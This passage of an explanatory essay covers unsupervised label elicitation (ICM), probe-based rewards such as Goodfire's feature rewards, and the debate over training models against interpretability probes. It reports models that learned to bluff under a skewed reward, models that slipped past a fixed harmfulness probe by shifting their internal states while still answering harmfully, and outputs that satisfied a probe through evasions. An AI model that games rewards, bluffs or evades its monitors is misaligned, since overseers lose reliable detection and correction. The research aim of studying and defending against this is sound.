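3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the rest of the set.
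4. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ falls as the search goes on. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search to escape from poor starting points.
6. Return to step 2.

The developers can then train the model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt as examples. Suppose the set contains the claims that honesty is less harmful than lying and that writing correct code is less harmful than rigging its tests. Labelling both true or both false would be consistent, but labelling both true scores higher because the model assigns a higher probability to "true" for each claim after seeing "true" for the other.

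Wen and colleagues compared ICM with human and verified labels, using Llama 3 models. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on each set of labels.

| Task | Source of the comparison labels | Trained on those labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school maths problems | Answer key | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Judge answers to TruthfulQA questions | Answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
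| Choose the more helpful and harmless response | One human label per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guess which of two blog posts a man wrote | Bloggers' own profiles | 80.5% | 79.7% |

ICM's labels matched the answer keys much better than those of an earlier label-free probe, which scored 67% on the maths task and 63% on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result is less informative than it looks, because labels based on a surface cue such as negation would also be easy to predict from one another. In the comparison of helpful responses, the answer key was the majority verdict of four people. ICM's labels predicted that verdict better than individual people's labels did, which shows that ICM can remove errors specific to individual raters. But if most people prefer a confident wrong response, this test counts that preference as correct.

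The blog test is better evidence about rater errors, because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the posts. Wen and colleagues asked five people to label 48 pairs of posts for training and 100 for testing. The human labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were right on the test pairs and 53.8% on the training pairs. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, as good as training on the correct answers. With 100 test pairs, the human figure could be off by about 10 points, but the gap would still be clear.

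Consistency here may mean only that each person's labels didn't contradict one another, so it doesn't show that the five people made the same mistakes. But the test does show that ICM can find a concept the available raters couldn't supply. This is probably because the training text contains a lot of writing by people whose gender is stated or obvious, so a model can learn faint differences in style that a reader would miss. The test doesn't show how ICM would handle a mistake made by the people who wrote the training text.

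Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models that used ICM's labels still did substantially better than those that used the randomly flipped ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes fit that understanding too, which makes them systematic, and averaging won't remove them.

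Much simpler methods do nearly as well. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) used about 2,000 examples to close 91 to 99% of the gap between untrained models and models trained on correct labels. With 30,000 examples, training on correct labels had a larger advantage, presumably because it was now teaching the models something new. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such techniques to draw superhuman knowledge out of very powerful models, since the techniques may fail where a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong. Such a belief is a text-shared error, and ICM's score rewards beliefs that most writers hold and apply consistently.

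### When another concept is easier to find

Wen and colleagues built one task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the only one that mentioned the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model surely has a concept of the sun, but nothing in the task connected it with quality. A few labels would have connected the two. Anything unusual that a developer or user wants has to come from people in some form, which reintroduces their mistakes.

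More worryingly, the model may find a different concept and apply it confidently. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this with several label-free probes and a prompting method in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. The prompting method stood in for ICM, which they did not run because it takes much more compute. They also fitted probes to very easy labelled examples, statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping the probes would transfer to harder questions.

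In one test, the model had to judge which of two solutions to a maths problem was right. Canavan and colleagues picked one solution at random and added a note that a character agreed with it. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when extra punctuation was added, and less than 2 when the tense was changed. The researchers attribute the larger drop to agreement being more salient to the model, meaning it stands out more among the things the model represents.

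Another test used politicians' and commentators' statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes. On comments from a news site, the methods tended to detect toxicity even with a prompt about sexual explicitness.

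These results also bear on using a small number of very reliable labels. Raters seldom share mistakes about which of two numbers is larger, but labels on such statements favour neither approval nor correctness, because the two concepts agree on easy questions. What the learner picks up then depends on its other biases, which led it to political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. Reliable labels help most on questions where careful and careless raters would disagree, which are also the most expensive to label.

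Because real collections of examples are often lopsided, Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could detect malicious computer commands after training on sets in which 99% or all of the commands were safe. Only the probe fitted to easy examples had an AUC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. The methods also assigned roughly as much confidence to claims about how politicians should act as to solutions to maths problems, although such claims may have no correct answer. Combining several probes, or mixing easy labels with label-free training, helped only in some cases.

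The tests of salient features used only the smaller model, and the researchers had planted some of the features. Wen and colleagues got better results with larger models on TruthfulQA, which suggests that a stronger model might represent truth more prominently. But developers would use these methods on questions without an answer key, where they would see no sign that a probe had found political leaning instead of truth.

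### Moral judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral questions using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model on 2,024 everyday judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Training on ICM's labels worked about as well as training on human labels.

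Results varied more on ETHICS, a set of short moral scenarios. Mistral 7B's accuracy on common-sense cases rose from 67% without examples to 96% with ICM, but its accuracy at comparing how pleasant two outcomes were rose only from 49% to 60%. A moral concept may be less salient when it depends on weighing consequences than when it follows a familiar rule.

"Accurate" here means that a label matches what crowdworkers said. The Norm Bank is presented as a record of its participants' views, and ETHICS excludes scenarios on which its annotators, from the United States, Canada and Britain, disagreed. ICM therefore recovered judgments that most of these people share, which helps predict their judgments and may help train a polite assistant. If the majority were wrong about a moral question, a method that found the right answer would score lower. The high scores are equally compatible with ICM having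 found a concept of what is right and a concept of what people like the annotators would approve of.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias by combining 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people. Pretrained models gave answers counted as failures in about 12% of cases, chatbots in 10%, and ICM in 4%. Since ICM favors labels that predict one another, it may have lowered the rate partly by encouraging the same answer for every group. Some failures may be accurate descriptions of the world. One item states that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country, and labeling it false could mean either that they don't have this right or that their government denies it. All the models failed less often when the statements said what rights people should have.

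## Training on the internal signal

A representation reward can remove errors that raters share only if its probe detects correctness instead of approval. Suppose, for example, that raters judge 1,000 answers. On 150 of them, every rater makes the same mistake, and on 50 of those 150, the writers of the training text make it too. On the other 850, each rater errs independently 15% of the time.

A majority of five raters is wrong about one of those 850 answers when at least three of the five slip, which has a probability of

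$$10(0.15)^3(0.85)^2 + 5(0.15)^4(0.85) + (0.15)^5 \approx 0.027$$

That comes to about 23 of the 850.

| Source of the verdicts | Wrong verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One rater | about 278 |
| Majority of five raters | about 173 |
| Majority of nine raters | about 155 |
| Probe that has learned the raters' shared mistakes | 150 |
| Internal signal that is wrong only where the text is wrong | 50 |

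A probe that has learned the raters' shared mistakes is barely better than nine raters. The other 100 corrections require a probe that follows correctness, but with enough labels, approval fits the raters' labels better than correctness does. The last row also depends on writers never being wrong where raters are right. If the text were wrong about another 100 of the 850 answers, the internal signal would do no better than a very large panel of raters.

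### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards. They applied it to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using about 20,000 requests for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. It works in four steps:

1. A probe reads Gemma's internal state as it writes and marks the stretches of text that make checkable claims, such as names and dates. An average answer contains about 65 of them.
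2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags the claim if the probability is at least 0.7.
3. Gemma reads the flagged claim in a separate context, chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. Another probe estimates the probability that the passage dealt with the error. There is one such probe for corrections and one for retractions, and their estimates supply the reward.

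The probes in step 4 read the internal state of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the passage, never that of the model in training. The copy also generates a written assessment of whether the passage is readable and specific, and a passage that fails receives no reward or a small penalty. In one example the researchers selected, the trained model wrote that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series, then corrected the number to seven.

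The probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.94 when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, had marked out the claims. In actual use, with corrections added to the text, 85% of the claims the probe flagged were false according to Gemini, and the probe caught 56% of all the false claims.

The reported 58% fall in false claims requires the probes to run alongside the trained model, choose the best of 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim, and insert it into the answer before the model continues. Of that fall, 10 percentage points come from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, about 15.8 per answer instead of 17.5. Another 35 come from the effect of the inserted passages on the rest of the answer, and 13 from fixing or retracting the flagged claims themselves. The trained model correctly retracted more claims than it fixed.

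Untrained Gemma with the same probes and inserted passages already made 31% fewer false claims, so training on the reward accounts for a good part of the 58% reduction. Without the probes, the trained model made only 10% fewer false claims.

The probes were also cheap. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost $344,064 in search fees over the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,818 in computing for the probes. The probe figure leaves out labelling the examples used to fit them, which would have cost very roughly $58,000 at the same search fee, assuming one request for each batch of ten claims. The saving is still large, and it grows with more training because developers pay for the labels only once.

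### Whose mistakes were in the labels

Gemini extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim was set aside as having insufficient information. Gemini also graded more than 600,000 corrections and retractions. Because the labels didn't come from hurried raters without a reference book, they contain few of the mistakes that such raters share.

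Gemini then graded the trained model's answers in the final test. If Gemini wrongly accepts a claim, that claim counts as true both in the probes' training data and in the results. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches. These checks would catch Gemini's individual errors but miss a mistake that most websites repeat.

The experiment therefore shows that probes can reproduce a good fact-checker's verdicts at a fraction of the cost. It doesn't test whether a model's internal signal can correct label errors that raters share.

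There is some evidence that the internal state holds information the model doesn't use when it judges in words. Using the probes to choose the best of 256 passages from untrained Gemma succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. But the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded passages, while Gemma had no training in giving such ratings.

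Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, also used reliable labels, which recorded whether a model's final answer was right. They trained a classifier to predict this from the model's hidden states, then used it to select among lines of reasoning. The classifier's AUC was close to 1.0 on school mathematics and about 0.8 on programming, and selecting with it improved the model's results. Because the labels were reliable, this experiment doesn't test errors that raters share either.

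A direct test would need labels that are wrong in a known way. Researchers could choose questions that textbooks answer clearly and give several raters two minutes each, without a reference book, to judge answers to them. Experts with unlimited time would judge the same answers to identify those that most raters get wrong. Such answers should be easy to collect, since evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task approved most of the persuasive wrong answers.

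The researchers would then fit an ordinary reward model and a probe to the same rater labels, train a policy on each, and have the experts grade the results. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a probe for correctness beats a probe for approval by only 10 percentage points in the 1,000-item count. On the 100 answers where raters are wrong and the text is right, the correctness probe would always be right and the approval probe always wrong.

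If the probe fitted to raters' labels failed, a second probe fitted to the experts' labels would help explain why. If the second probe succeeded on those 100 answers, the model would represent the right verdicts and the raters' labels would have caused the failure. If it also failed, the model might not represent those verdicts in a form that such a probe can read. One could run the same test on label-free methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization.

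### How training changes the importance of an error

An error in a reward can affect far more than the single dataset item affected by a label error, because the policy generates its own outputs and training shifts it toward whatever scores well.

Many developers use a method that samples several answers to the same question, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let $q$ be the share of right answers in the group. Suppose the reward approves right answers with probability $t$ and wrong answers with probability $f$, and pays 1 for approval. A right answer then beats the group's average by an expected

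$$t - [qt + (1-q)f] = (1-q)(t-f)$$

Training favours right answers whenever $t$ is greater than $f$. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites the same condition from Rad and colleagues, who found that a noisy checker reverses learning only if it approves wrong answers more often than right ones.

In the 1,000-item count, a single rater approves right answers 85% of the time and wrong ones 15% of the time on the 850 ordinary questions. The gap between these rates is 0.70 instead of 1, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. On the other 150 questions the gap is $-1$. With enough training, a policy that could learn each kind of question separately would avoid the rater's roughly 128 individual errors and get all 850 ordinary questions right, but it would learn the shared errors and get all 150 of the others wrong.

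The number could also rise above 150. If raters made those mistakes because the answers sounded confident, a policy could learn to sound confident on every question, including those it can't answer correctly.

A very rare mistake can become common when answers are selected for high reward. Suppose 1 in 100 answers is wrong in a way that earns a higher reward than any correct answer. A developer who checks a random sample will find few of these answers. But a developer who generates $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose one of them with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 28% for 32 answers and 92% for 256.

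Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The policy that best balances reward $r$ against this penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the overrated kind of answer scores 0.5 higher than everything else and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises it from 1% of the answers to 60%.

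Scattered errors do much less harm. If the reward overrates just as many answers but they have no feature in common, the policy has to learn each one separately, because a change that raises the score on one question does nothing for the next. Choosing the best of many answers will pick some that were overrated by chance, which wastes part of the selection. But those answers are no worse than average, so the selection still tends to help.

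Prasad and colleagues' results include a small example of a consistent error shaping what a model learned. The probes that supplied the reward had been trained only on responses to false claims, and under the published rules only a correction or a retraction could earn a positive reward. But the probe also wrongly flagged about 1.2 true claims per answer. Gemma stood by these claims about 37% of the time before training and almost never afterward. The method still reduced errors overall because correctly flagged claims were eight times as common, and the 58% figure accounts for the loss of true claims.

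Bottman and Oblomkov studied how small an excess reward is enough to change what a model learns. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a program is correct. A test can confirm "buggy" if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, but no test can prove "correct". The reward is $b$ for "correct", which is not checked, and $r$ for a valid failing input. If the model finds a valid input with probability $p$, an honest attempt on a buggy program gets an average reward of $pr$, whereas calling the program correct always gets $b$. This predicts that the model will stay honest when $pr/b$ is above 1.

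Honesty did not collapse in any of their training runs above that threshold. In a similar task with logic puzzles, they set the ratio at 0.92, so an honest attempt initially received 8% less reward than a bluff. After 160 steps, the models in three runs gave the honest verdict on only 20% to 47% of the puzzles where a bluff was possible. The models had no more than 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately designed the reward to favor bluffing. Errors that raters share could favor bluffing in the same way, if raters are more likely to approve a confident claim they can't check than an honest attempt that might fail.

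### A robot that scored well and failed

Developers can also use internal signals to reward actions. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tried this in simulation on Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim for it. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many separate features, to find features associated with the stages of a task and with success.

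The researchers turned these features into a reward without further training. The robot generated several candidate sequences of movements and carried out the highest-scoring one. The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed the task from only one of four starting points, the same as when the researchers chose sequences at random or used random features. Octo's normal procedure succeeded from all four.

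Four starting points are too few to measure a success rate. Random choices did equally badly, so some of the harm may have come from interfering with the robot's normal choices rather than from the features. But the experiment shows that increasing a feature can fail to produce success, even when the feature is easy to increase and correlates with success in ordinary behaviour.

### The dispute over training on internals

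Many safety researchers object to this kind of training for another reason. They hope to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to audit finished models for lying or hidden aims. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of either, the model may learn to represent the same thing in a form that the detector misses. The developers would then have a model that still misbehaves and a detector that no longer works. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. A comment in the discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* makes a similar point, that the selection pressure moves into the parts of a model that nobody understands.

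Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues did their work, accepts in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) that naive versions of the technique fail in this way. In a naive version, training works backwards through the probe to calculate how to change the network's internal state to improve the score. When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead, the policy's own internal state has no effect on the score, so the policy can improve its reward only by writing something different. Prasad and colleagues argue that this made it easier for the model to change its behaviour than to fool the probe.

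Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. When used to choose the best of 32 passages, the probes did about equally well whether applied to the trained model or the original. In both cases, about 23% of the correctly flagged claims were fixed and 32% to 33% were properly retracted. They accept that more optimisation might change this.

Goodfire also suggests using different tools for training and for auditing. Training needs tools that use little enough compute to run millions of times, whereas an audit happens once before release and can use slow, thorough ones. Goodfire acknowledges in the essay that most current tools share assumptions about how networks store information, so the training and auditing tools might fail together.

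The frozen copy helps more with hiding than with shared errors. It stops the policy from changing how an answer is represented, but it keeps every mistake it began with. If it represents the two medicines as safe together, the reward will favour saying so throughout training.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda argued that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and saw no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on internals. Some things may also be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda was more worried about refitting the probe repeatedly during training, because this pushes the model to become hard to probe at all. If the probe stayed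 fixed, Nanda guessed, developers could probably fit a new one afterwards.

A commenter replied that developers need to keep a detector that they never use in training. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that one may still work when another fails. Another comment pointed out that developers have long trained against ordinary reward models, which are built much like probes, and that this doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability.

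### Later experiments

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the version that critics fear most, with training working directly through the probe. The researchers trained two models that comply with harmful requests to be less harmful, and a third, Qwen3-14B, to be more honest. The probe scored the model's internal state $h$ at each word fragment as $z(h)$, with positive scores meaning harmful or dishonest. The penalty for each fragment was

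$$\max(0,\; 1 + z(h))$$

This penalty falls to zero once the score is safely negative, at $-1$ or below. A second penalty limited how far the model could drift from its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

With a fixed probe on the harmfulness task, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Training had moved the models' internal states to the other side of the probe's boundary. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe at each of several layers, and to 0.75 with several at each layer.

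This is consistent with Prasad and colleagues' success with frozen probes. They froze both the probe and the network it read, so only the words the policy wrote could affect the score. Here the probe was fixed but the network it read kept changing, so training could get around the probe directly by changing that network.

The researchers then fitted new probes to the trained models. These had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the figures before training. Repeated refitting did not make these properties hard to probe, which Nanda had feared might happen. The paper does not establish what stronger optimisation would do.

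The models also found unintended ways to satisfy the probes. They openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One model, asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it described as a "bomb dish". Many other responses were garbled, especially from one of the two models. The probe penalised harmful content but provided no signal about what a good answer would look like. The honesty training had no such side effect, and the model stayed coherent while challenging false premises.

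Bottman and Oblomkov found that information about the truth can also survive training on a bad reward. After honesty collapsed on the easier logic puzzles, a probe fitted before training could still separate the two kinds of puzzle. But its scores had shifted, so with the original cutoff it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles where the models were now bluffing. Its output on those puzzles matched the bluffs, although a new cutoff would have exposed them.

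The same paper reports two other results from 2026. Fel and colleagues found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable when its score is used as a reward, provided training doesn't backpropagate through the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, a new task-specific probe could still distinguish code that cheated from honest code, while general deception probes did much worse. Together with the experiment on updated probes, these results suggest that the signal often remains, but that an old or very general probe may no longer detect it properly.

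None of these experiments used labels with an error that the raters were known to share. Updating a probe wouldn't have removed such an error, because the researchers refitted it to the same labelled examples each time. If the people who labelled those examples had all mistaken one kind of harmful answer for a safe one, every update would have taught the probe the same mistake again.
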